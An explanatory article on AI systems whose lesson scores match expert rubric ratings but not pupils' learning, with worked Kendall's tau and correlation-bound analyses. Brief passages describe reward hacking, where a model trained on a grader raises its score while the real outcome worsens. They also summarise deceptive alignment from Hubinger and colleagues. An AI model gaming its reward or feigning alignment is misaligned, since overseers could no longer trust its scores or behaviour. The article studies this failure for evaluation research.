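# Proxy alignment without impact alignment: AI systems that match expert ratings but not the outcomes the ratings stand for

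## What it means to match the experts and miss the outcome

Proxy alignment without impact alignment occurs when an artificial intelligence (AI) system's scores agree with those of trained experts, or experts score its work highly, but the outcome those ratings stand for does not follow. Hardy and Kim (2026) gave the failure this name in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, after comparing language models' scores for school lessons with what the pupils learned. The failure can go unnoticed, and it is a risk wherever people judge a system by expert opinion because the outcome itself comes late or is expensive to measure. A hospital may learn only months later whether computer-generated advice helped a patient, and a school has to wait for end-of-year tests. Until then, somebody must decide whether the system works, often with only expert ratings to go on.

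Trained raters usually produce those ratings with a rubric, a written list of criteria with a scale for each. School lessons make a good test case because a few research projects have collected both rubric scores and pupils' test results for the same classrooms.

### Five lessons, ten pairs

Suppose an AI system reads the transcripts of five mathematics lessons, each by a different teacher, and uses a rubric to score the teaching from 1 to 7. Trained raters score the same lessons with the same rubric. At the end of the year, the school calculates how many test points each class scored above or below what its earlier results predicted. The table gives invented figures for the AI scores, the rater scores and the test results relative to prediction.

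| Lesson | System score (S) | Expert score (X) | Learning gain (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6.5 | −4 |
| B | 5 | 5.5 | −2 |
| C | 4 | 3.5 | +1 |
| D | 3 | 4 | +5 |
| E | 2 | 2.5 | +3 |

S is the system score, X is the expert score that a trained human rater gives under the rubric, and Y is the intended outcome, the real-world result the rubric is meant to track. The expert score is a proxy for that outcome, much as doctors use blood pressure as a surrogate endpoint in place of the strokes that matter to patients. Proxy alignment here means agreement between S and X, and impact alignment means agreement between S and Y. Both are matters of degree, and a system can have high proxy alignment with no impact alignment.

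The system in the table looks like a capable rater. It puts A first, B second and E last, as the experts do, and differs from them only over C and D. But its scores match the learning gains about as badly as they could. If the school chose the two teachers with the highest system scores to train their colleagues, it would get A and B, whose classes averaged three points below expectation. Choosing two teachers at random would give an average of 0.6 points above expectation, and the classes of the two lowest-scoring teachers averaged four points above.

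Kendall's tau, a statistic Maurice Kendall published in 1938, measures each kind of agreement by comparing how two sources order every possible pair of lessons. Tau (τ) is the share of pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It runs from 1, when they put every pair in the same order, to −1, when they put every pair in opposite orders. It is 0 when the two shares are equal.

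Five lessons make ten pairs. The system and the experts order nine of them alike; the exception is C and D. So

τ(S, X) = 9/10 − 1/10 = 0.8.

Now compare the system with the learning gains. Lesson A has the highest score and the lowest gain, so all four pairs that contain it come out in opposite orders. So do B's pairs with C, D and E, and C's pairs with D and E. Only D and E come out right, and

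τ(S, Y) = 1/10 − 9/10 = −0.8.

The experts also do badly. They order two pairs (C with D, and D with E) as the gains do and the other eight the opposite way, so τ(X, Y) = −0.6. The system disagrees with the experts on only one pair in ten and is wrong on nine, so the experts must be wrong on most of those nine. If S and X agreed less closely, the experts could order most pairs correctly while the system ordered most of them incorrectly.

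If there are no ties, a tau of t against the outcome also means that a source orders a randomly chosen pair correctly with probability (1 + t)/2. A source with a tau of 0.8 orders 90% of pairs correctly, and one with a tau of 0.1 orders 55% correctly, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

Real scores contain ties, especially on short scales, and the version of the formula that Hardy and Kim use allows for them. Give each pair of lessons i and j a value sᵢⱼ of +1 if the system scores i above j, −1 if it scores i below j, and 0 if the scores tie. Define yᵢⱼ in the same way from the outcomes. Then, summing over all pairs,

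τ(S, Y) = Σ sᵢⱼyᵢⱼ / √(Σ sᵢⱼ² × Σ yᵢⱼ²).

With no ties, each sum under the root equals the number of pairs, and the formula reduces to the simple count. Ties can make a system look better than it is. If the system in the table gave C and D the same score, its one disagreement with the experts would disappear, leaving a numerator of 9 and a denominator of √(9 × 10), or about 9.49. Its τ with the experts would rise from 0.8 to 0.95, even though it would distinguish between fewer lessons than before.

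Tau uses only order, so it stays the same if a lenient system adds a point to every value of S. This makes it suitable for comparing people with language models, which may use the same scale very differently. However, tau ignores the size of differences. The gains of C and D are four points apart and those of D and E only two, but both pairs count equally.

### Graders and workers

The system in the example is a grader, which scores other people's work. An AI system can also be a worker, which produces work for others to score, such as a lesson plan or feedback on a pupil's homework. Graders and workers must meet different requirements to be impact-aligned.

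A grader has impact alignment to the extent that it ranks cases in the order of their outcomes, so that τ(S, Y) is well above zero on the kind of case it will be used on. The features it scores need not cause the outcome. For example, a barometer ranks days quite well by their chance of rain, even though moving its needle doesn't change the weather.

Suppose a language model, acting as a worker, rewrites the plan for lesson E, and the raters now give the lesson 5.5 instead of 2.5. The worker has done well on the proxy. It has impact alignment only if raising the rubric score also raises the outcome, meaning that a class that follows the new plan learns more than the same class would have learned from the old one. Ranking existing lessons cannot establish this causal claim, however well the ranking matches the gains. Somebody has to try the new plan and compare its results with those of the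 old one.

A rubric can rank lessons correctly but be a poor guide to improving them, or the reverse. If effective teachers tend to keep tidy whiteboards, a rubric that rewards tidy whiteboards will rank teachers correctly, but a model that designs tidier whiteboards will raise scores without improving learning. In contrast, teachers may spend the most time on pupils' misunderstandings in classes where many pupils are struggling for reasons that no statistical adjustment catches. Lessons with a lot of this work could then rank near the bottom for learning, even though the work helps every class that receives it. A model that relied on it to grade lessons would rank them badly, while a model that helped teachers do more of it would help pupils learn.

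Developers combine the two roles when they use a grader's scores to train a worker. This creates a risk of reward hacking, in which a model raises the score it is trained on while doing worse on the outcome the score stands for.

### Where the expert scores and the learning gains come from

Filling in the X and Y columns for real lessons takes years. *National Center for Teacher Effectiveness Main Study* (Kane, Hill and Staiger, 2022) describes three years of data on mathematics teaching in about 50 American schools and 300 classrooms, including lesson observations, pupil assessments and teacher surveys. Hardy and Kim drew their lessons from this collection. Human raters watched the lessons on video and scored them with two rubrics, and the language models later read transcripts. The raters had to pass a certification and keep recalibrating their scoring throughout.

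The Classroom Assessment Scoring System, or CLASS, applies to teaching in any subject. Trained observers use it to rate interactions between teacher and pupils from 1 to 7 in three domains, which EdInstruments' *Classroom Assessment Scoring System (CLASS)* lists as emotional support, classroom organization and instructional support. Each domain contains narrower dimensions. For the upper elementary grades, these include content understanding, quality of feedback and instructional dialogue, according to *CLASS Age Levels*, a chart from Teachstone, the company that publishes the rubric. In the version used for the classroom data, one rater scored each lesson on 12 items every 15 minutes.

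The Mathematical Quality of Instruction instrument, or MQI, looks at the mathematics. A group at the University of Michigan, whose description appears in LMT's *Our video coding measure*, developed an early version of it. The four main dimensions, as the developers set them out in Harvard Graduate School of Education's *Mathematical Quality of Instruction (MQI)*, are:

- richness, the depth of the mathematics on offer, including explanations and links between ideas;
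- errors and imprecision in the teacher's mathematics, including sloppy notation;
- working with students, which covers whether the teacher understands what pupils say about the mathematics and responds to it well;
- student participation in reasoning, such as pupils giving explanations or asking mathematical questions of their own.

At least two raters scored every seven and a half minutes of each lesson from 1 to 3 on 13 MQI items. Many of the items concern specific practices that do not occur in most of these segments, so the lowest score and ties are both very common.

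Scoring of this kind is expensive, which is a large part of why people want language models to do it. The MQI developers put the price at $1,600 a teacher for three recorded lessons with two raters each. They had serious uses in mind, such as checking on teachers whose pupils had gained little and screening teachers before promoting them to coaching posts. With three lessons and two raters, they reported reliabilities between 0.68 and 0.82 for the four dimensions, where the maximum is 1. Reliability is the extent to which repeated measurements of the same thing agree, even if they are all wrong in the same way, as with a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy.

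Whether the rubrics measure the right thing depends on their link to learning. EdInstruments describes the CLASS dimensions as linked to student achievement, and the MQI developers reported a statistically significant relation between MQI scores and pupils' learning gains. A significant relation can still be weak, so these statements are a reason to try the rubrics as proxies but don't show how far we can rely on them.

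The learning gains come from a value-added measure, a statistical estimate of how much a teacher's pupils learned beyond what their earlier results and background predict. In the simplest version, an analyst uses the records of many pupils to predict each child's end-of-year test score, subtracts the prediction from the actual score, and averages the differences over the teacher's class. If a class's predicted average is 60 and its actual average is 63, the teacher's value added is +3. Fuller versions also adjust for factors such as classmates' influence on one another.

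Hardy and Kim call value-added measures the gold standard for estimating a teacher's effect on achievement, but also imperfect estimates with high variance, and both descriptions are fair. A value-added measure is calculated for a teacher over a year, whereas a rubric score is given to part of a single lesson. In the invented table, each lesson had its own gain in the Y column only because each had a different teacher. In real data, two lessons by the same teacher in the same year share one value of Y, so comparing them cannot be used to test impact alignment.

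### The phrase and its older meanings

Hardy and Kim, both at Stanford University, presented their paper at the July 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in San Diego. They describe language model evaluation as a chain of proxies. Benchmarks, the standard tests of a model's knowledge, stand in for a practical task such as scoring a lesson, and success at the task stands in for an intended impact such as learning. They use "proxy alignment without impact alignment" to describe cases where success at the task does not track the intended impact. In their study, the models that agreed better with expert ratings did not agree correspondingly better with learning, and in many cases their scores were negatively related to it.

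The terms "proxy alignment" and "impact alignment" already had other meanings in alignment theory, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. A reader who assumes those meanings will misread the terms here.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) use the term "proxy alignment" in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They apply it to a model that is itself an optimiser, meaning that it searches among possible actions or plans for those that do best by an objective represented inside it. Training selects the model by a "base objective", but the model's internal objective may be different. The model is proxy-aligned if it has learned to pursue a stand-in for the base objective that happens to score well in training. In one of their examples, a cleaning robot's internal objective is the number of times it has swept a dusty floor. Sweeping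 makes floors clean in training, so the robot scores well. If it later finds a way to scatter the dust back onto the floor, it will do so in order to sweep again. Another of their robots aims to collect dust in its vacuum cleaner, which works until it finds a potted plant and vacuums up the soil.

In that older sense, a proxy-aligned model is defective even if its training objective was perfect, because the stand-in is inside the model. For Hardy and Kim, the stand-in is the expert score, which is visible and outside the model, and a system with high proxy alignment has passed a test that people deliberately set. Hubinger and colleagues do describe a measurement similar to the one in the five-lesson example. In earlier work, Borja Ibarz and others plotted a learned reward against the true reward for the same stretches of behaviour and took a steadily rising relation as a sign of alignment.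 Tau between S and Y summarises the same kind of check in one number.

"Impact alignment" has a broader meaning in *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* (Hubinger, 2020), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, than it does here. In that post, an agent is impact-aligned if it takes no actions that we would judge to be bad, from problematic to catastrophic. This usually contrasts with intent alignment, which concerns what the agent's behaviour aims at, because an agent can aim at the right thing and still do harm through incompetence. Here, impact alignment concerns a single named outcome and comes in degrees. A grader that ordered lessons at random would have no impact alignment with respect to learning, even if it never did anything dangerous.

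Outer alignment is the standard category that best fits this failure. Hubinger and colleagues define the outer alignment problem as closing the gap between the training objective and the programmers' intended goal. Inner alignment concerns the gap between the training objective and whatever objective a model acquires. When developers train or choose a system for its agreement with experts, that agreement is the objective and student learning is the goal. The gap between them may arise because the experts are wrong about which lessons teach well. It may also arise because the experts are roughly right but the system disagrees with them on the points that affect learning. An agreement score will not reveal this second problem because it counts all disagreements alike.

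A measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once people make the measure a target, a pattern known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. For example, teachers who know that raters count mathematical questions can ask more of them, whether or not the questions are good. But a proxy can also fail before anyone targets it. In the five-lesson example, nobody was trying to raise a score, and the scores pointed the wrong way from the start.

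A system can match the raters and miss the outcome without deception or any internal goal. Hubinger and colleagues do discuss deceptive alignment, in which a model understands its training objective and performs well on it as a means to some other end, but the failure described here can arise in something as simple as a short formula. Suppose teachers whose lessons score highly tend to use more technical terms. A formula that counts those terms in a transcript might agree quite well with raters and still rank classes in the reverse order of how much their pupils learned. The formula would have no hidden aims to find, but comparing its scores with the learning gains would reveal the fault.

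## Why agreement with experts does not carry over to outcomes

Lessons that the system rates highly should produce more learning if the system's ratings match the experts' very closely and the experts' ratings predict learning very well. If either relationship is weak, the system may be much better than the experts at picking out effective lessons, or it may do worse than chance.

### Counting the disputed pairs

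Suppose the system puts 80 of 100 pairs of lessons, with no ties, in the same order as the experts, and the experts put 53 of the pairs in the same order as the learning gains. That 53% rate is equivalent to a tau of 0.06, within the range that Hardy and Kim report for human raters.

On the 80 of 100 pairs where the system and the experts agree, they are either both right or both wrong. On each of the other 20, exactly one of them is right, since a pair has only two possible orders. The experts order 53 of the 100 pairs correctly. If they are right on all 20 disputed pairs, the system orders 53 − 20 = 33 pairs correctly. If they are wrong on all 20, it orders 53 + 20 = 73 correctly. So a system with 80% agreement could be right about learning anywhere from 33% to 73% of the time.

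For the general rule, let p be the share of pairs on which the system agrees with the experts, q the share on which the experts agree with the outcome, and s the share on which the system agrees with the outcome. Let d be the share of disputed pairs on which the experts are right. Then

s = q + (1 − p)(1 − 2d).

Setting d to 1 gives the minimum, p + q − 1, and setting it to 0 gives the maximum, 1 − (p − q). Sometimes d cannot go that far. Experts who are right on only 10 pairs cannot be right on 20 disputed ones, so the system must be right on at least 10 of those. With this adjustment, the limits are

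|p + q − 1| ≤ s ≤ 1 − |p − q|.

In the earlier example of five lessons, p was 0.9 and q was 0.2, so the system had to order between 10% and 30% of pairs correctly. It ordered 10% correctly, the minimum in that range.

A system is guaranteed to beat a coin toss only if the experts' accuracy and its rate of agreement with them add up to more than 150%. If the experts are right on 53% of pairs, the system would have to agree with them on more than 97% for that guarantee.

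The same limits apply to tau, which is twice the share of correctly ordered pairs minus one:

|τ(S, X) + τ(X, Y)| − 1 ≤ τ(S, Y) ≤ 1 − |τ(S, X) − τ(X, Y)|.

With the other two taus at 0.60 and 0.06, τ(S, Y) lies between −0.34 and 0.46. *Compatibility and attainability of matrices of correlation-based measures of concordance* (Hofert and Koike, 2018) gives an inequality of the same form for the correlations between three variables that each take one of two values with equal probability.

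### The limits for ordinary correlations

Many studies report the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, r, instead of tau. It also runs from −1 to 1, but it takes account of the size of differences as well as their order, and it measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. In this case r(S, Y) must lie within

r(S, X) · r(X, Y) ± √[(1 − r(S, X)²)(1 − r(X, Y)²)].

Suppose the system's scores correlate at 0.65 with the expert scores, and the expert scores correlate at 0.18 with learning. Hardy and Kim quote the 0.18 figure from earlier research on CLASS. The product of the two correlations is 0.117 and the square root is about 0.748, so r(S, Y), the correlation between the system's scores and learning, can be anything from −0.63 to 0.86.

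To derive the limits, put all three sets of scores on the same scale by subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. The correlation between two sets is then the average product of their matching scores. Next, split the system score and the outcome into a part that the expert score predicts and a remainder:

S = r(S, X) · X + √(1 − r(S, X)²) · U

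Y = r(X, Y) · X + √(1 − r(X, Y)²) · V.

The remainders U and V have a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation with X. Multiplying the two lines together and averaging gives

r(S, Y) = r(S, X) · r(X, Y) + √[(1 − r(S, X)²)(1 − r(X, Y)²)] · r(U, V).

The limits follow because r(U, V) must be between −1 and 1. *When is correlation transitive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives this proof and shows that both limits can be reached.

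*Nearly parallel is nearly transitive* (Cook, 2019) treats variables as arrows and the correlation between two of them as the cosine of the angle between their arrows. A correlation of 0.65 is an angle of about 49 degrees, and one of 0.18 is about 80 degrees. The angle between the system and the outcome can therefore be anywhere from about 30 degrees, if their arrows lie on the same side of the experts' arrow, to about 129 degrees, if they lie on opposite sides.

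A system's scores can correlate positively with experts' ratings, and those ratings with learning, while the scores correlate negatively with learning. The system's correlation with learning is certain to be positive only when the squares of the other two correlations sum to more than 1. *Correlation is not transitive, in general at least*, on R-bloggers, also derives this condition. If the experts' ratings correlate with learning at 0.18, the system would have to correlate with the experts at more than 0.98, and two trained people rarely agree that closely about a lesson. If the system correlates with the experts at 0.65, their ratings would have to correlate with learning at more than 0.76.

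The limits should match the statistic. For three measures, the formula for r also holds for Spearman's rank correlation, which is r calculated on ranks. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The exact dimensional threshold for Spearman rank-correlation compatibility*, completed the proof that ordinary and Spearman correlations have the same limits for up to nine measures but not for ten or more. Kendall's tau has different limits even for three measures. With taus of 0.60 and 0.06, the formula for r would give a range of −0.76 to 0.83, about twice as wide as the range from counting pairs. The wider range is still useful for real rubric scores, which often contain ties, because the counting argument fails when there are ties. The version of tau that allows for ties has the same form as a correlation, so it stays within the wider limits.

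### What the system adds of its own

U is the part of the system's score that the expert score does not predict. It includes random variation and anything the system consistently rewards that the experts don't. At a correlation of 0.65, the experts' scores account for 42% of the variation in the system's scores (0.65 squared), and U accounts for the other 58%.

In terms of this split,

r(S, Y) = r(S, X) · r(X, Y) + √(1 − r(S, X)²) · r(U, Y),

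which for the example is 0.117 + 0.76 · r(U, Y). If the own part is unrelated to learning, the system's correlation with learning is just the product, 0.117. It turns negative only if the own part goes with worse learning, but a correlation of about −0.15 is enough. On the other hand, if the own part correlates with learning at more than about 0.08, the system predicts learning better than the experts do.

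The table keeps the experts' correlation with learning at 0.18 and varies the system's agreement with them.

| r(S, X) | Lowest possible r(S, Y) | r(S, Y) if own part is unrelated to learning | Highest possible r(S, Y) | r(S, Y) is negative if r(U, Y) is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.76 | 0.09 | 0.94 | −0.10 |
| 0.65 | −0.63 | 0.12 | 0.86 | −0.15 |
| 0.80 | −0.45 | 0.14 | 0.73 | −0.24 |
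| 0.90 | −0.27 | 0.16 | 0.59 | −0.37 |
| 0.95 | −0.14 | 0.17 | 0.48 | −0.55 |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.32 | (cannot be negative) |

Closer agreement with experts makes a bad result less likely, but it also limits how good the result can be. A system that imitated the experts perfectly would have the same correlation with learning as they do, 0.18, so developers who work only on agreement are moving the system towards that weak correlation.

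Baseball records show that a measure can correlate positively with a proxy but negatively with the outcome the proxy predicts. Good Morning America describes an analysis of New York Yankees batting records by Langford, Schwertman and Owens. Players who hit more triples tended to have more base hits overall, and players with more base hits tended to hit more home runs, but players who hit more triples tended to hit fewer home runs. A plausible reason is that a triple, which takes the batter to third base, depends on speed as well as good hitting, and the fastest runners are often not the most powerful hitters. The surrogate paradox in medicine is a causal counterpart, in which a treatment improves a marker of good health but harms patients.

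Nobody has yet identified why some language models' lesson scores correlate negatively with learning. If expert scores go with better learning and a model agrees with the experts, a negative correlation between the model's scores and learning means that the part of its scores not shared with the experts goes with worse learning. Hardy and Kim found negative correlations of this kind and suggest that the models may rely on fluency, emotional tone, signs of participation and stylistic norms in the transcript. Each of these features could plausibly distort the scores, but Hardy and Kim did not test them separately.

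A fluent lesson reads well in a transcript because the teacher speaks in full sentences and the pupils answer correctly, but they may have learned the material last year. When a class struggles with a new idea, the transcript is full of false starts and wrong answers, even if the pupils are learning a lot. Warmth can also mislead, because a transcript records words of praise but not whether the pupils take any notice, which raters can see on video. A lesson with many pupil turns looks participatory even if most of them are one-word answers to factual questions.

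A cue unrelated to learning would only weaken the correlation between the system's scores and learning gains. For the correlation to be negative, the cue would have to be more common in classes that learn less, among lessons that experts score the same. Researchers could test whether a model responds to a cue such as praise by adding it to a transcript, leaving the mathematics unchanged, and having the model score the transcript again. They would still need data on learning gains to find out whether the cue is associated with better or worse teaching.

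### What noisy measurement can explain

Rubric scores and value-added measures both contain a lot of random error, so a sceptic might put a poor correlation with learning down to bad measurement. Random error does weaken correlations. It makes each set of scores more spread out without making the two sets move together any more than before. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the standard formula, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman:

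observed r = true r × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other).

Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between cases. Dividing an observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities corrects it for measurement error. In an example from *Towards the Validation of Executive Functioning Assessments*, two measures with reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.70 have an observed correlation of 0.50, so the corrected correlation is 0.50/√0.56, or 0.67.

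Adding more lessons makes the estimate of the weakened correlation more precise but does not correct it, as the textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* points out. To recover the true correlation, researchers need better measures, or repeated measurements to estimate the size of the error.

Hardy and Kim had two value-added measures for each teacher and year, one from state tests and one from tests used in the research project. Both are noisy estimates of the same thing, so the correlation between them indicates how reliable they are. To correct for the noise, they divided each tau between scores and learning by the square root of that correlation. If the correlation were 0.49, they would divide by 0.7, and an observed tau of 0.07 would become 0.10. This is Spearman's formula, which is meant for ordinary correlations, so using it with tau is an approximation. The correction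 cannot change the order of the systems, because every system's result is divided by the same number.

Correcting for random error also cannot change a correlation's sign, because the divisor is always positive. If a system's scores are negatively correlated with learning, the correction makes the correlation more negative. With the reliabilities in the worked example, an observed correlation of −0.50 becomes −0.67.

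Correcting a correlation for unreliable measurement also adds no precision. A correlation close to zero can have the wrong sign by chance in a small sample, and dividing it by a number below 1 makes the error larger. When reliabilities are low, the corrected figures are very unstable. In a simulation in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize*, the true correlation was 0.80 and the corrected estimates ranged from 0.38 to an impossible 1.72. A corrected correlation should therefore be reported with a margin of error that also allows for uncertainty in the reliabilities.

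All this assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If they are related, measurement error can strengthen a correlation as well as weaken it, and *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* gives separate corrections for these cases. The correction for related additive errors adds or subtracts a term, so it can change the correlation's sign. Suppose that value-added measures do not fully allow for the difficulties of some classes, and that teachers in those classes offer a lot of encouragement, which a model rewards. The model's scores would then appear more negatively related to learning than they are. Hardy and Kim tried to rule out such explanations by adjusting the learning measure for class composition, earlier achievement, school characteristics and other factors, and the models' average relation with learning was still negative. An unrecorded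 influence could still contribute, but ordinary random error alone could not produce a consistently negative relation.

Noise in the expert scores is also a reason to expect the system to predict learning better than the product, 0.117, implies. Suppose the system's scores and the outcome are related only through the quality that the experts are trying to judge, and the experts judge it with a reliability of 0.65. Some of what the system's scores don't share with the experts' scores is then real quality that the raters missed through random error. The expected correlation with learning rises to 0.117/0.65, or 0.18, so noisy raters make a negative result harder to dismiss.

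Correcting the experts' correlation with learning does little to restore the guarantee either. Even if the correction doubled it from 0.18 to 0.36, the system's correlation with the experts would have to exceed 0.93 to guarantee that the system correlated positively with learning.

### How likely the bad cases are

One could object that these limits are mathematically correct but almost never reached. For the correlation to reach −0.63, the part of the system's ratings that is unrelated to the experts' ratings would need a perfect negative correlation with the part of learning that the experts fail to predict, which is unlikely for any real grader. *When is correlation transitive* also contains a result that supports the objection. If the three variables point in random directions, apart from having the two known correlations, the third correlation is on average the product of the other two.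 On this view, 0.117 is the sensible guess for the example.

The objection is right about the extremes, and −0.63 should not be treated as a forecast. When we know only two of the correlations, their product is a reasonable first estimate of the third, but it is discouragingly low, since two correlations of 0.3 give only 0.09. However, the part of a language model's scores that is unrelated to expert ratings isn't random. It comes from how the model processes text, which may bias scores in the same direction across many lessons. Averaging over several models won't remove this bias if the models share it.

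A system can also do worse than chance. In the example of 100 pairs, the experts are right on 53 overall. If they are right on 12 of the 20 disputed pairs, the system is right on the other 8, plus the 41 agreed pairs that the experts order correctly, for a total of 49, when chance would give 50. This only requires the experts to be a little better on the disputed pairs than on the rest, which could easily happen if they notice things on the video that a transcript leaves out.

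The most useful data for narrowing the range are therefore outcomes for cases where the system and the experts disagree. A school district that cannot afford to study every class could start with those where the two scores are furthest apart and check which score better predicted learning. Knowing what causes the disagreement would also help, a point commenters on the LessWrong post make about correlations in general. For example, if the part of the system's score not shared with the experts' ratings mostly reflected praise, existing research on praise and learning would give some idea of whether that part is likely to rise or fall with learning.

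Both of the known correlations must also describe the same kind of lesson. In *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies*, Safer and Watson (2008) calculate how strong two correlations must be to guarantee a given level for the third, with the aim of linking variables from different studies. If the AI's correlation with expert ratings and the ratings' correlation with learning are equal, each must be about 0.81 to guarantee that the AI's scores correlate at least 0.3 with learning. That guarantee fails if a developer measures agreement on clear, carefully chosen recordings but takes the correlation between expert ratings and learning from a study of everyday lessons.

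Researchers need a fairly large sample to test directly how the part of an AI's ratings that experts' ratings don't share relates to outcomes. If the correlation between that part and student learning were −0.15, they would need about 180 independent outcomes for the correlation to be two standard errors from zero. In schools, that means about 180 different teachers, however many lessons each one contributes.

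## Choosing the outcome and checking the experts against it

Before comparing a system with experts, an evaluator has to write down the outcome the rubric is for, such as learning, and then measure how well the experts' scores predict it. The experts' accuracy is the baseline for judging the system, since a system that predicts learning poorly may be no worse than the people it would replace.

### Writing down the outcome

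"Pupils learn more" is too vague to check. A usable statement must specify which pupils, on what measure, when, and compared with whom. For example, fourth-grade pupils should score higher on the state mathematics test in May than pupils in other classes who had similar earlier results and backgrounds.

The choice of outcome can change the answer. The Measures of Effective Teaching (MET) project, a three-year American study, gave pupils a second mathematics test besides the state one, to check their grasp of concepts. The Gates Foundation's *Gathering Feedback for Teaching* (2012), the project's report on classroom observation, reports a correlation of only 0.45 between teachers' underlying effects on the two tests. Many teachers who look strong on one test must therefore look ordinary on the other. Evaluators should choose the outcome before seeing the results, because otherwise they could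 pick whichever test made the rubric look better.

A rubric is a set of hypotheses about which kinds of teaching help pupils. Under the Framework for Teaching, a general rubric by the consultant Charlotte Danielson, teachers score low if they ask a few pupils rapid yes-or-no questions, and high if they give the whole class time to think and ask pupils to explain their reasoning. Only data on pupils can show whether classes learn more from the second kind of questioning, even though most teachers would approve of it.

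### How analysts estimate learning gains

Most of the evidence on teaching uses value-added measures as the outcome. A simple version starts with an equation for each pupil's end-of-year score, A:

A = a + bP + cB + dC + u + e.

P is the pupil's score a year earlier, B is background characteristics such as family income, and C is the average characteristics of the class. The teacher's value added, u, is the same for every pupil in the class, and e is everything else that affected the pupil's result, including luck. The analyst estimates a, b, c and d from the records of thousands of pupils.

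If a class averages three points more than the equation predicts, the first estimate of u is +3. But a class can score above its prediction by luck, so analysts usually shrink the estimate towards zero by multiplying it by its reliability. The Gates Foundation reported a reliability of 0.48 for one mathematics class, which would reduce +3 to about +1.4. For English it was 0.20, which would reduce +3 to +0.6.

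Hill, Blazar and colleagues (2013), in *Examining High and Low Value-Added Mathematics Instruction*, used a fuller model that included earlier mathematics and reading scores, gender, race, eligibility for subsidised lunches, special education, English proficiency, and class and school averages. It also separated the teacher's lasting effect from influences specific to one class or year, such as a dog barking outside on test day.

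Value-added measures are not very stable from year to year. Studies that Hill and colleagues review found correlations of 0.2 to 0.5 between a teacher's results in one year and the next. In North Carolina the average correlation was 0.55, rising to 0.65 when analysts compared three-year averages. Hardy and Kim compare the accuracy of these measures to that of forecasting a baseball pitcher's results from one season to the next. In Hill and colleagues' sample, most teachers' margins of error overlapped, even though each teacher had three years of test scores and the sample deliberately combined teachers from the top, middle and bottom of the rankings.

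More data reduces noise but not bias. Suppose a head teacher always gives one favoured colleague the pupils whose parents help with homework. If the records do not mention homework, the equation attributes the effect of the parents' help to that colleague.

Random assignment can test for this. Researchers first estimate each teacher's value added in an ordinary year. The next year they assign classes to teachers within each school by lottery, and check whether the new classes' results differ by as much as the estimates predicted. If the estimates reflected only the sorting of pupils, the differences would disappear. The MET teachers agreed to such a lottery in the project's second year. *The content, predictive power, and potential bias* (Gill, Shoji and colleagues, 2016) cites that experiment and two other studies as growing evidence that value-added models can largely account for differences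 between teachers' pupils.

This is good evidence against the worst suspicions about value-added measures, but a lottery within schools cannot show whether comparisons between schools are fair, and some MET pupils did not end up in the class they were assigned. A measure that is right on average can also mislead about an unusual class. Hill and colleagues' observers confidently placed one teacher in the top group, but that teacher's value added was only middling, possibly because the pupils had started so far ahead that the test left them little room to improve.

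### How well observers predict learning

The MET project is the largest test of whether observers' scores predict these gains. Its observation report covers 1,333 teachers in six school districts and more than 44,500 pupils. A testing company trained over 900 observers, who scored 7,491 videos of lessons. Most of the observers had a background in teaching but no special expertise. They used five rubrics, including CLASS and MQI, but did not score every lesson on every rubric.

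The researchers compared each teacher's observation scores from one class with the same teacher's value added in a different class. If both came from one class, unusually attentive pupils could impress the observers and also do well in the test, which would make the rubric look better than it was. Using two classes removes that problem unless the same teacher always gets attentive pupils.

On all five rubrics, teachers with higher scores tended to have pupils who learned more. On three of them, including CLASS, pupils of teachers in the top quarter learned about 1.5 months more mathematics than comparable pupils elsewhere, and pupils of teachers in the bottom quarter learned about one month less. The gap between teachers with at least 12 years' experience and those with three or fewer was half a month. Observers' ratings were therefore more informative than seniority, which school districts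 often use to set pay and decide layoffs.

Even so, the relation was weak. The correlation of 0.18 between CLASS scores and learning that Hardy and Kim cite comes from this project, and they give 0.09 for MQI. When two measures both follow a bell curve and have a straight-line relation, a correlation of r means that one orders a randomly chosen pair as the other does with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

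with the angle in radians. That comes to about 53% for MQI and 56% for CLASS, where guessing would give 50%. The correlation also shows how useful the scores are for selection. A district that chose the quarter of its teachers with the highest CLASS scores would get 18% of the improvement in average value added that it would get by choosing on value added itself. Guarino and Stacy (2012), in *Review of Gathering Feedback for Teaching*, an independent assessment, likewise describe the relation as weak but positive.

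Part of the weakness comes from the observers. The reliability of one observer's score for one lesson was between 0.14 and 0.37, depending on the rubric. Averaging four lessons, each with a different observer, raised it to about 0.65 for most rubrics but only 0.39 for MQI. That is far below the roughly 0.80 that Hill and colleagues cite from a small earlier study of MQI, in which two raters each scored four lessons. The MET observers trained online, and MQI raters complained in about a fifth of cases that they could not read the board clearly. A specialist team's scores might therefore predict learning better than the 0.09 suggests, and an evaluator should measure reliability with the raters who will do the scoring.

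Gill and colleagues examined which parts of teaching were most closely related to value added. They sorted the content of the five rubrics into ten dimensions and had enough MET data to test seven. For each of the seven, they averaged each teacher's scores across rubrics and estimated the correlation with the part of value added that stays stable over time, which gives higher figures than a single year's results would. Classroom management had the highest correlation at 0.28, followed by pupils' intellectual engagement at 0.22 and feedback at 0.20. Content understanding, which includes the depth and accuracy of the teacher's explanations, had the lowest at 0.13. These are the same MET teachers as before, so the results refine the earlier finding but do not independently confirm it.

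They also used the lottery to check whether the pupils in the room affected the observers' scores. In English lessons, teachers who drew classes with more pupils from ethnic minorities tended to score lower on two of the three rubrics. Mathematics lessons showed little sign of this. A system that matches the experts' scores will reproduce this error where it occurs.

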